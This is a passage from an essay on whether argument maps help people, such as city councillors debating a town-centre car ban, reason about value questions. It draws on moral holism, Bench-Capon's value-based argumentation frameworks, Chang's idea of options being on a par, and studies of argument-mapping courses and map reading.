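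The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but if the remark would also be offensive, the humour may stop being a reason at all, rather than remain a reason that is outweighed. Holists call the offensiveness a defeater. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler, because without it the humour would give no reason to speak. An intensifier, such as a gloomy mood that needs lifting, strengthens a reason, and an attenuator weakens it.

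The same reason can also count for closing a town centre to cars in one place and against it in another. If closure would mean fewer visitors, that is a reason against it in a town whose shops are failing, but a reason for it in a town where crowds spill into the road. Someone who copied the claim from one town's map of arguments to the other's would put it on the wrong side. The standard lists that researchers use to measure coverage carry the same risk if they record which answer each view supports.

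Within one town's map, holism is less of a threat, because a reason only has to count for or against the proposal in that case. The facts of the case can still change during the debate. The Yes debater's permit scheme altered the proposal, which changed the force of the objection about disabled residents. The car map labels both the permit scheme and the objection that the forecast assumed electric buses as "attacks". The objection about buses undermines the forecast whatever the council decides, but the permit scheme answers the objection about disabled residents only while the city issues permits. If a later council abolished them, that objection would regain its full force.

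A few more labels would record this:

- Supports: Fewer residents would fall ill.
  - Strengthened by: Children did nothing to cause the pollution.
- Attacks: The closure would cut some disabled residents off from the hospital.
  - Cancelled by: Permits, for those who qualify and for as long as the city issues them.

Some philosophers who reject holism would put all these conditions into the reason itself. The full reason for making the remark would then be that it is funny, harmless and welcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a worry that such detailed reasons would seldom recur in other cases. This worry matters for a theory of ethics, but hardly for a map that a council will use once. But long claims are harder to read and to challenge point by point, so separate labels are probably better.

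Others accept holism but deny that it rules out general principles, because rules might determine when a consideration counts as a reason. They cite Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy's side replies that any such rules would be "cosmic accidents". A mapmaker doesn't have to settle this, because the labels need only describe what cancels or strengthens a reason in the debate being mapped.

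The map fits best with W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties. In 1930, Ross held that we always have some duty to do certain kinds of act, such as showing gratitude, but that another duty may matter more in the circumstances. He didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. The map similarly marks each reason "for" or "against" and leaves the weighing to the reader. Ross's view seems right about preventing illness, since it is hard to imagine a case where that would be no reason to act. It is less convincing about the freedom to drive, since few people would say that a drunk driver's freedom is even a weak reason to let them drive.

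Selim Berker raises a more serious difficulty for holists, who usually say that a reason is something that "counts in favour" of an act. Berker argues that this phrase no longer has a clear meaning if no rule that anyone could write down determines how reasons combine into an overall judgment. The word "supports" on a map would have the same problem. The mapmaker could answer that each councillor has some way of combining reasons, even if she can't state it. But "supports" might then mean slightly different things to different councillors.

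### What to include and how to count it

A mapmaker also has to decide which considerations to include, and this already involves some weighing. For example, closing the centre would make the road markings last longer. Leaving that out means judging that it has almost no weight, and nobody would dispute that judgment. But if the debaters have raised nine considerations and the map has room for four, the mapmaker has to rank them.

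Some considerations are hard to include or omit without taking sides. Suppose several residents oppose the closure because they dislike cyclists and don't want to see more of them. One councillor thinks this counts as a reason because the residents live there, but another thinks that disliking a group of people is never a reason for a policy. Whoever lists the reasons sides with the first councillor by including the dislike and with the second by omitting it.

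The mapmaker could include every consideration that someone affected by the closure sincerely offers, and note who rejects it as a reason. This still requires a judgment about whose opinions count, but a much smaller one than a verdict, because the mapmaker decides only whether a consideration counts, not how much. Listing reasons therefore involves weighing them roughly, while a debate with a verdict requires both rough and finer weighing.

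An inclusive rule leads to the opposite problem, false balance, which means presenting a weak case as though it were as good as a strong one. If somebody makes a false factual claim, such as that exhaust fumes are harmless, the mapmaker can mark it as false with a local verdict. But no test shows that one claim about values deserves less space than another.

Even an honest mapmaker can mislead readers who judge balance by counting claims. If the mapmaker moves the children's innocence underneath the health claim, as the example about multiplying suggests, the case for closure drops from two main reasons to one, while the case for keeping the cars still has two. The count changes because of a technical choice about how two reasons combine, without any new information about cars.

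A defender of maps might say that the map can show how strong each reason is without naming a winner. Whether this works depends on what the map measures:

- **Evidence for factual claims.** A label could say "measured in a trial", "forecast" or "disputed". Readers learn which claims to rely on, and can't add the labels together.
- **Popularity.** Suppose a survey finds that 80 per cent of residents call health very important, 30 per cent say so of freedom, and 5 per cent say so of hospital access for disabled people. The figures may all be accurate, but a reader could take them for weights, and the access objection would look trivial because it affects few people. The map would also have to say how badly it affects them.
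- **One scale for everything.** A score for each reason, on a scale that all the reasons share, lets anyone work out which side is ahead. This is a verdict in all but name, like the numerical strengths that argumentation software assigns to claims.

The defence therefore works for evidence but fails once readers can add up the scores. Even without scores, a map will sometimes clearly favour one answer. If factual checks removed every reason for keeping the cars, the councillors would see only reasons for closure. The mapmaker shouldn't add a weak objection just to fill the other side.

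### Options that are on a par

A judge who must pick a winner or declare a tie assumes that the first option is better, the second is better, or the two are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. Two options are on a par if neither is better and they aren't equally good, but people can still compare them.

Two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a councillor has studied the closure carefully and thinks neither closing the centre nor keeping the cars is better. The city then offers to add one bench to the closed streets. If the options had been equal, the bench would make closure better. She still thinks neither is better, so they weren't equal.

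Chang argues, roughly as follows, that the councillor can compare clean air with freedom even if they seem too different. A closure so badly planned that it hardly improves the air and keeps ambulances out is plainly worse than keeping the cars, so people can compare the two. Very small improvements could gradually turn that plan into the good closure the councillor was considering. No single small step seems enough to make two comparable options incomparable, so the good closure must still be comparable with keeping the cars.

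Critics can question that step, since removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. They can also say that the comparison is vague, with no definite answer to whether closure is better, rather than an example of a fourth way options can be related.

If Chang is right, demanding a winner produces a false answer whenever the options are on a par, and allowing ties doesn't solve the problem. Calling the car question a tie would imply that the bench settles it. A judge who had to choose would do so for some reason other than the merits, such as which debater was more eloquent, and debaters would learn from that choice. The judge could be allowed to answer "on a par", but a debater could then try to win by arguing for that verdict on every difficult question, as one could by arguing that the options are incomparable.

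Not all questions that look hard are cases of parity. Chang's account also allows comparisons between higher and lower goods, in which one option is emphatically better. Reaching a hospital and finding a convenient parking space are very different goods, but reaching the hospital is clearly better.

### Working out what follows from a ranking of values

A technical compromise lets readers supply the weights. Bench-Capon's 2003 paper *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* starts from disputes such as whether to raise taxes, where one side wants more equality and the other wants more enterprise. Both sides may accept that higher taxes would increase equality, that lower taxes would increase enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good, and disagree only about which matters more.

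In Bench-Capon's framework, each argument promotes a value, such as health, and an audience is a ranking of these values. One argument defeats another for an audience if it attacks that argument and the audience doesn't prefer the attacked argument's value. So an attack succeeds even when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. Facts rank above every value for every audience, because Bench-Capon regards denying them as wishful thinking.

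The result for one audience takes four steps to work out:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. Remove every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arguments are left to accept or remove.

Bench-Capon proves that this gives exactly one result as long as no arguments attack each other in a circle while all promoting the same value.

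The car debate can be written as seven arguments. They assume that the closure now includes the permit scheme.

| Name | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Buses | The 40 per cent forecast assumed electric buses that the city has not bought. | Fact |
| Permits | Disabled residents who qualify for permits would keep their access. | Fact |
| Forecast | Close the centre, because pollution would fall by 40 per cent. | Health |
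| Illness | Close the centre, because even a 15 per cent fall would prevent illness. | Health |
| Isolation | Keep the cars, because closure would cut off disabled residents who qualify for permits. | Access |
| Exclusion | Keep the cars, because closure would cut off disabled residents who don't qualify. | Access |
| Freedom | Keep the cars, because people would need permission to drive in. | Freedom |

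Buses attacks Forecast, and Permits attacks Isolation. Each argument for closing also attacks each argument for keeping the cars, and the other way round.

For an audience that ranks health first, access and freedom arguments cannot defeat health arguments. Nothing attacks Buses or Permits, and no attack on Illness succeeds, so all three stand. Buses defeats Forecast, and Illness defeats every argument for keeping the cars, so this audience should close the centre.

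For an audience that ranks access first, health second and freedom last, Buses and Permits stand again, and so does Exclusion, because the health arguments can't defeat it. Exclusion then defeats Illness. Illness would otherwise defeat Freedom, but no other argument attacks Freedom, so it stands too. This audience should keep the cars, and one of its two reasons rests on freedom, the value it ranks lowest.

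| Argument | Health first | Access first | Freedom first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Permits | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Forecast | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Illness | Stands | Falls | Falls |
| Isolation | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Exclusion | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| Freedom | Falls | Stands | Stands |

The order of the second and third values makes no difference to these results. Every audience accepts Buses and Permits, so they are what Bench-Capon calls objectively acceptable. Every audience rejects Forecast and Isolation, so the councillors can stop arguing about them. Their disagreement is over Illness, Exclusion and Freedom.

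In the car debate, the two facts are the only arguments that every audience accepts, but in other debates every audience can also accept an argument based on a value. In Bench-Capon's main example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin and, to save his life, takes some from the house of another diabetic, Carla, who is out. The argument that Hal was justified promotes life. The argument that he violated Carla's property rights attacks it, and the argument that he can compensate her attacks the property argument. A fourth argument, that a person too poor to pay should still be allowed to take the insulin, also promotes life and attacks the compensation argument.

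People who rank life first think Hal was justified because life outranks property, and they don't require him to compensate Carla. People who rank property first also think he was justified, but because they require him to compensate her, which answers the property objection.

The framework also shows what might change someone's mind. An audience that ranks access first wouldn't change its mind if the Yes debater described another illness that closure would prevent, because Exclusion would defeat that argument as it defeated Illness. But if the city funded a door-to-door minibus for disabled residents who don't qualify for permits, Exclusion would no longer apply for any audience. An audience that ranked access first and health second would then support closing the centre.

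### What the ranking leaves out

The framework does not account for the size of an effect. Illness wins for the health-first audience whether pollution falls by 15 per cent or 1 per cent, and Exclusion wins for the access-first audience whether it concerns five residents or 5,000. The argument about the 40 per cent forecast, which took up half the debate, does not change any of the results. Most people don't rank values this strictly. They would give up some access for a large gain in health, but not for a tiny one.

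It also faces the problem of what to include. Bench-Capon assumes that the two sides agree on which arguments to consider and which attack which, and that everyone accepts each value as worth promoting. Factual disputes must also be settled first. If one debater says that pollution would fall by more in winter and the other denies it, the two claims attack each other and neither outranks the other, so a determined opponent can believe whichever suits him.

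In the framework, each argument promotes only one value, although closing the centre might serve both health and children's freedom to move around on their own. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) extends it to arguments that promote several values.

Counting audiences would also be a mistake. Three values can be ranked in six ways, and the centre stays open to cars under four of them only because two of the three values favour cars. Adding a second value in favour of closure, such as quiet, would split the 24 possible rankings evenly.

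An audience with no preference between health and access can consistently either accept Illness and close the centre, or accept Exclusion and Freedom and keep the cars. Someone who thinks the options are on a par would probably prefer this description to a tie, since it gives her two defensible positions without suggesting that adding a bench to one option would settle the choice.

### Whether a conditional answer is still a verdict

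"If you rank health first, you should close the centre" is closer to a local verdict, because it claims that a conclusion follows from a ranking. It is not a verdict on the car ban, since a councillor who ranks access first can agree with it and still vote to keep the cars.

A map of the arguments becomes a verdict when someone ranks the values for the reader. Suppose the system asks a councillor five questions, infers that she puts health first, and tells her to close the centre. She may follow this advice as readily as any other, even though badly chosen questions could have made it wrong. Showing her the result of every ranking side by side would leave the choice with her.

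A councillor may not have a ranking to choose, and the conditionals could help her find that out. If she thinks she puts health above everything, she would learn that she is committed to closing the centre for a 1 per cent fall in pollution. If she can't accept that, her values are more complicated than her ranking, which she wouldn't have learned from a plain verdict.

Conditional answers also suit training, because a judge can check whether a conclusion follows from a ranking of values without agreeing with the ranking. But the debaters would then argue about which value each argument promotes. The No debater could say that Exclusion is about health, since residents who can't reach the hospital will miss treatment. Exclusion and Illness would then promote the same value and defeat each other, and the health-first audience would no longer have a single answer. To decide whether the health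 label is fair, the judge would have to define health, and a judge who wants the centre closed may prefer a narrower definition.

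## Whether people reason better with argument maps

Even a map with fair labels is worth making only if it helps the councillors think. People who recommend maps may mean that making one teaches reasoning, that reading one helps people understand a dispute, or that groups deliberate better with one. The most encouraging evidence concerns students who make their own maps. The evidence is weaker for reading a map that someone else made, which is what the councillors would be doing.

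### Learning to reason by making maps

In the late 1990s, Tim van Gelder's group at the University of Melbourne built a critical-thinking course around argument mapping. Students practised intensively with mapping software, typically by working out the argument in a short text. They took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the course. Van Gelder (2015) reports in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that their skills improved by about 20 per cent, an effect size of about 0.87.

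The effect size here is the average gain divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.87 means that the average student ends up scoring higher than about four-fifths of the class did at the start.

The Melbourne course had no control group, so the gain includes whatever the students would have learned anyway. Sceptics also suspected that it came from van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own method. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy reports that when he took over the lectures, as an inexperienced teacher from outside, his class of about 135 students gained 0.72, compared with an average of about 0.8 under van Gelder. Van Gelder's enthusiasm is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, although he had written the materials and still taught two of the nine tutorial groups. Twardy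 acknowledges that he had no explicit control group either, and that the classes he compared differed in teacher, size, material, ability and motivation.

By 2015, van Gelder had pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses, many of them unpublished, and found an average effect size of around 0.7. He noted that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises Abrami and colleagues' review of critical-thinking teaching in general. The average effect size was 0.39 in studies that tested one group before and after, 0.33 in studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments.

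Van Gelder's 0.7 is best compared with 0.39, because both come from before-and-after studies. Mapping is still well ahead, but this doesn't show that the diagrams caused the difference. The 15 most intensive mapping courses, which averaged 0.85, also set a lot of homework and had highly skilled instructors. Students might have gained as much from the same hours of practice in prose.

The size of the measured effect also depends on the test. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, note that most earlier studies used the California test, which they consider unreliable. When students took both that test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large.

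Cullen and colleagues therefore used the LSAT questions and added a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week mapping seminar in classes of 15. In class, they mapped passages of philosophy in twos and threes with help from three instructors. Each week they also mapped new texts on their own and revised their maps after getting comments. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students who had no training in argument analysis. The researchers focused their recruiting for this group on students who had wanted to join the seminar but couldn't get a place.

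The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, and the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The effect size for the difference was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04).

The researchers could not assign students at random, and the comparison group started with slightly higher scores (17.4 correct answers compared with 15.9). Students who started lower tended to improve more, so the seminar's lead was partly due to its students' lower starting scores. After the researchers adjusted for this, the lead fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

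A bigger limitation is that the comparison group received no special teaching, while the seminar students practised for at least ten hours a week and got individual feedback. Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of the intensive course. They had begun laboratory experiments in which one group learned from diagrams and another from matching prose. A more recent review, *Charting the field* (2025), says many studies imply that mapping improves argumentation and critical thinking, but the evidence still needs consolidating.

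Few councillors will spend 120 hours learning to map arguments. If mapping does teach reasoning, the person who draws a council's map learns the most from it. Having a language model draw the map would save that person a lot of work but also deprive them of the practice.

### Reading a finished map

Experiments on reading maps are closer to the council's situation. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010), 400 undergraduates had ten minutes to study arguments about whether computers can think, taken from Robert Horn's large maps of that debate. Some studied a map and others plain text. The map readers remembered more of the argument but did not understand it better.

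*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three follow-up experiments by the same researchers. In the first, 131 students read 30 claims about thinking computers, either as a map or as text. In a memory test, they saw statements from the argument and had to recall the reason or objection attached to each. Map readers scored higher than text readers, whether they studied in a lecture hall (8.0 vs. 5.8 out of 28) or alone in a booth (6.2 vs. 4.3).

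These scores are low, and the test may have favoured the map readers. It printed "Because" or "But" under each statement, with space for an answer, which is close to how a map labels its links.

In the comprehension test, students judged whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the idea that computers can think. Someone guessing would get six right on average. Text readers averaged 7.1 in the lecture hall and 7.4 in the booths, while map readers averaged 6.6 and 6.5. The differences between maps and text were not statistically significant, but the result is still disappointing because maps are mainly meant to show which claims support which.

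Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students had too little time, concentrated on memorising, or needed more training than a single lecture. Another possible reason is that a map's links relate each claim to the one directly above it, while the test asked about the claim at the top. A reader of the car map, for example, must follow two links to see that the permit scheme helps the case for closure. A mapmaker could make this unnecessary by also marking each claim with the side it helps.

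In the second experiment, the students had 15 minutes to study 30 or 50 claims about whether aggression has a biological cause. They took a memory test straight away and again a week later. The table gives their average scores out of 24.

| Claims | When tested | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Straight away | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| 30 | A week later | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| 50 | Straight away | 5.26 | 6.47 |
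| 50 | A week later | 3.94 | 4.05 |

Maps had a clear advantage in the immediate test, but a week later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only 199 of the 286 students came back for the second test, so a small lasting advantage would have been hard to detect. The 50-claim argument was harder to remember than the 30-claim one in either format. The map's immediate advantage was also smaller for the larger argument, though that difference could be due to chance.

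Remembering the map matters less for councillors than for students, because councillors can keep it in front of them when they vote, but its size probably matters for both. The car map has 19 claims, but a map drawn from many debates could have hundreds. If 50 claims are too many for students to absorb in 15 minutes, councillors will probably read only part of a large map.

In the third experiment, 136 students read 30 claims about the right to bear arms. Each then wrote a summary, filled in 12 blank lines in an outline, or filled in 12 blank boxes in a map. The average memory scores were 4.8 for the summary, 7.8 for the outline and 9.4 for the map. Scores were clearly higher for both structured formats than for the summary, but the difference between the map and the outline was not statistically significant. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that arranging claims in a hierarchy may matter more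 than arranging them in space. If so, an indented list like the car map may work about as well as a diagram of boxes and arrows, while being much easier to print.

### Readers who count the boxes

Students in those experiments were learning an argument, but councillors have to take a side. *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions* (2018) describes four experiments on how the look of a map affects that choice. In the first, participants saw empty boxes, imagined that they contained arguments, and decided whether they would be for or against. They tended to choose the side with more boxes, larger boxes, or both.

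The other experiments used real arguments. What the arguments said strongly influenced people's decisions, but the number on each side still had an effect. The size of the boxes had less consistent effects. The effect of number supports the worry that splitting one claim into three makes a case look stronger, even to people who read the claims.

Readers also use the layout to guess what the mapmaker thinks. In another study, *Show me your opinion*, some people drew argument diagrams and others tried to work out the position each diagram took, sometimes with the text, graphic cues or colour removed. Readers did best with both text and graphic cues, but graphic cues alone seemed very important. A mapmaker who leaves out the verdict could therefore still reveal an opinion through spacing and emphasis.

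The experiment with empty boxes suggests a way to check a map before the council sees it. The mapmaker could delete the text of the arguments, keep the lines and labels, and ask 100 people which side they would choose. If 70 chose closure, the layout itself would be biased towards closure.

The car map might fail this test. It has two main claims on each side, but the branches for closure take up 11 lines and the branches against it take up seven. Two of the 11 lines are the No debater's objections to the pollution forecast, so the side for closure is longer partly because of flaws in the Yes debater's case. A reader who skims the map would see only the longer list. Moving the dispute about the forecast to a separate page would shorten that side, but readers might then miss the dispute.

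### Groups that build a map together

A council could also let residents add to the map. Kialo and the Deliberatorium, a system Mark Klein developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both let many people contribute to one shared map. Residents could raise considerations that two AI debaters would miss, such as the shopkeepers nobody mentioned in the car debate.

Letting residents add claims to a map also creates work for moderators. Suppose 200 residents each add five claims, a moderator needs four minutes to check and place each one, and a fifth of the claims are duplicates. These invented figures would mean about 67 hours of moderation and a map of 800 claims, roughly 40 times the size of the car map. A council considering such a platform should therefore ask how many of the people who signed up posted anything, how many hours the moderators worked, and how many claims they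 had to merge.

Participation is the easiest of these to count, but it is only a rough guide to the quality of a discussion. Turkstra and colleagues mention that COLLAGREE, an online forum with human facilitators, drew more opinions than traditional town hall meetings. That is useful if the aim is coverage, but it doesn't show that the participants understood each other better. COLLAGREE's success also may not carry over to maps, where contributors must write an opinion and also decide which claim it supports or attacks.

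The Princeton students drew maps together in groups of two or three, and Cullen and colleagues think this collaboration was part of why the seminar worked. But they tested the students individually and did not ask any group to reach a decision. To show that groups deliberate better with maps, researchers would need to give some groups a map and others the same arguments as text, then compare their discussions.

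### Machine-drawn maps in use

The trials of software that builds arguments for people are small, and they mostly measure what users thought of it. Twelve people tried ARGSBASE, the tool that draws a map while a user talks with language models. They chose their own topics and then filled in a questionnaire, and all of them thought the tool had strong potential for practical reasoning. The study didn't compare them with people using an ordinary chatbot. Turkstra and colleagues say future studies should do this and test the tool on real decisions. They also expect it to overwhelm people who want quick advice, and think it suits decisions that involve values or have high stakes.

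*Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* describes an older evaluation in which readers' own knowledge mattered a great deal. Biologists and non-biologists looked at results that a program had reached by building arguments from biological data. Most of the non-biologists read the results correctly but rated their own understanding at only 3 out of 9. The biologists rated theirs at 7, and more than half of them overrode the program's results with what they already knew. They did this most in a scenario where the researchers had arbitrarily changed the confidence the program assigned to its evidence, so they had good reason to object.

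Councillors are in some ways like those biologists, because they know their own city. One who knows that the bus to the hospital stops running at six o'clock should be able to add that to the map. Half of the users preferred arguments drawn as a diagram and 44 per cent preferred text, so the council may want both.

Clinicians have tried a related system over a longer period. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 months spent with a Norwegian team whose software estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team's explanations of how the model worked did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph won their trust by letting them compare the prediction with their own assessment of the child.

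Sporsem and colleagues interpret this using Miller's idea that a system should help people test their own judgments. But the software gave a risk score, which is still a kind of verdict, rather than evidence for and against a diagnosis. The trial covered only nine infants and three clinicians, who saw each prediction after they had decided on treatment. It therefore can't show whether the software would improve decisions, and the clinicians' trust doesn't show that the predictions were right. Deciding first is still worth copying, because a councillor who forms a view before opening the map can compare the two.

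The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues tests more directly the effect of giving people evidence without a recommendation, but its participants saw calculated evidence, not a map of arguments. Vasileiou and colleagues write that if people and AI systems are to build maps together, researchers would need to measure whether such teams make fewer errors than people or AI systems working alone, whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in the map, and whether corrections take so long that working without the system would be quicker. Correction time matters to a council because its staff would have to check every link that a language model had drawn.

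### What carries over to value questions

Almost all the gains in these studies are on tests with right answers. An LSAT question has one correct option, and whether a claim supports the idea that computers can think also has a correct answer. The decision on the car ban has no correct answer to score. A councillor who improved at the LSAT would probably be better at noticing that the forecast assumed electric buses, but might be no better at deciding how much weight to give freedom.

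The Princeton essays are the best evidence that some of the benefit carries over. The seminar's reading included moral philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson on abortion and Philippa Foot on killing and letting die. For part of the course, the seminar students read the same texts and wrote essays on the same topics as students in a large philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay, or what the researchers hoped to find, scored the essays from 1 to 9 on three questions.

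| Question | Seminar (15 essays) | Lecture course (44 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| How well structured is the essay? | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| How accurately does it present the arguments? | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| How well does the student understand them? | 7.5 | 5.8 |

None of these questions depends on whether the student reached the right conclusion, so researchers could ask them about an essay on the car ban. The evidence is limited to one grader and 15 seminar essays, and the seminar students had received far more individual attention than those in the lecture course. The seminar students had also learned to make maps, so their essays don't show how just reading a map would affect someone's reasoning.

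Mapping also gives people a way to find the unstated values in an argument. Twardy's students used a check called the Rabbit Rule, which requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear somewhere in each reason. A conclusion about rabbits, for instance, needs a reason that mentions rabbits. In Twardy's example, an editorial argues that Australia should provide safe injecting rooms because they would cut deaths among heroin users. "Should" appears in the conclusion but not in the reason, so the student has to add a premise, such as that the country should prevent these deaths as long as the harm to society isn't too great.

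Applying the same rule would have caught the Yes debater's unstated premise about preventing illness. Twardy found that even bright students kept forgetting to apply the rule for about half the semester, although they knew it by heart and it was easy to use. A councillor reading a map would probably not apply it unprompted, so the mapmaker should.

Readers' tendency to favor the side with more boxes probably carries over to value questions, and may well be stronger there. Readers can ignore the layout when they know the answer to a factual question, but those torn between clean air and freedom have less to weigh against the impression that one side has more arguments.

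Researchers could measure how well people reason about a value question without deciding who is right. They could ask readers to write out the case they disagree with, and have people who hold that view mark it for accuracy. They could also test whether readers know which claims depend on others, for example by asking which claims on the map would change if the city bought electric buses. That question has a right answer regardless of the reader's views on cars.

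Changes of mind are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues could count the people who moved from a right answer to a wrong one after reading an AI debate about COVID-19, but nobody can do that for the car ban, which has no agreed right answer. A reader may change sides because of a good argument or because one side's list of arguments was longer.

One solution is to compare changes of mind prompted by a relevant reason with those prompted by an irrelevant one. Suppose researchers give 200 people the arguments about the car ban, half as a map and half as text, and ask how they would vote. They then tell some people in each group that the city has cancelled the permit scheme, which is a reason to reconsider closure. The others see the same arguments again with one objection to closure split into two, which gives them no new reason to reconsider.

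| What changed | Text readers who switched | Map readers who switched |
|---|---|---|
| The city cancels the permits | 18% | 30% |
| One objection becomes two | 9% | 4% |

In these invented results, the people who read maps responded more to the facts and less to the presentation. If the figures in the second row were reversed, maps would also have made people more sensitive to the number of boxes. Neither result would settle how the council should vote, but a map that influenced people mainly through its layout would not be worth giving them.
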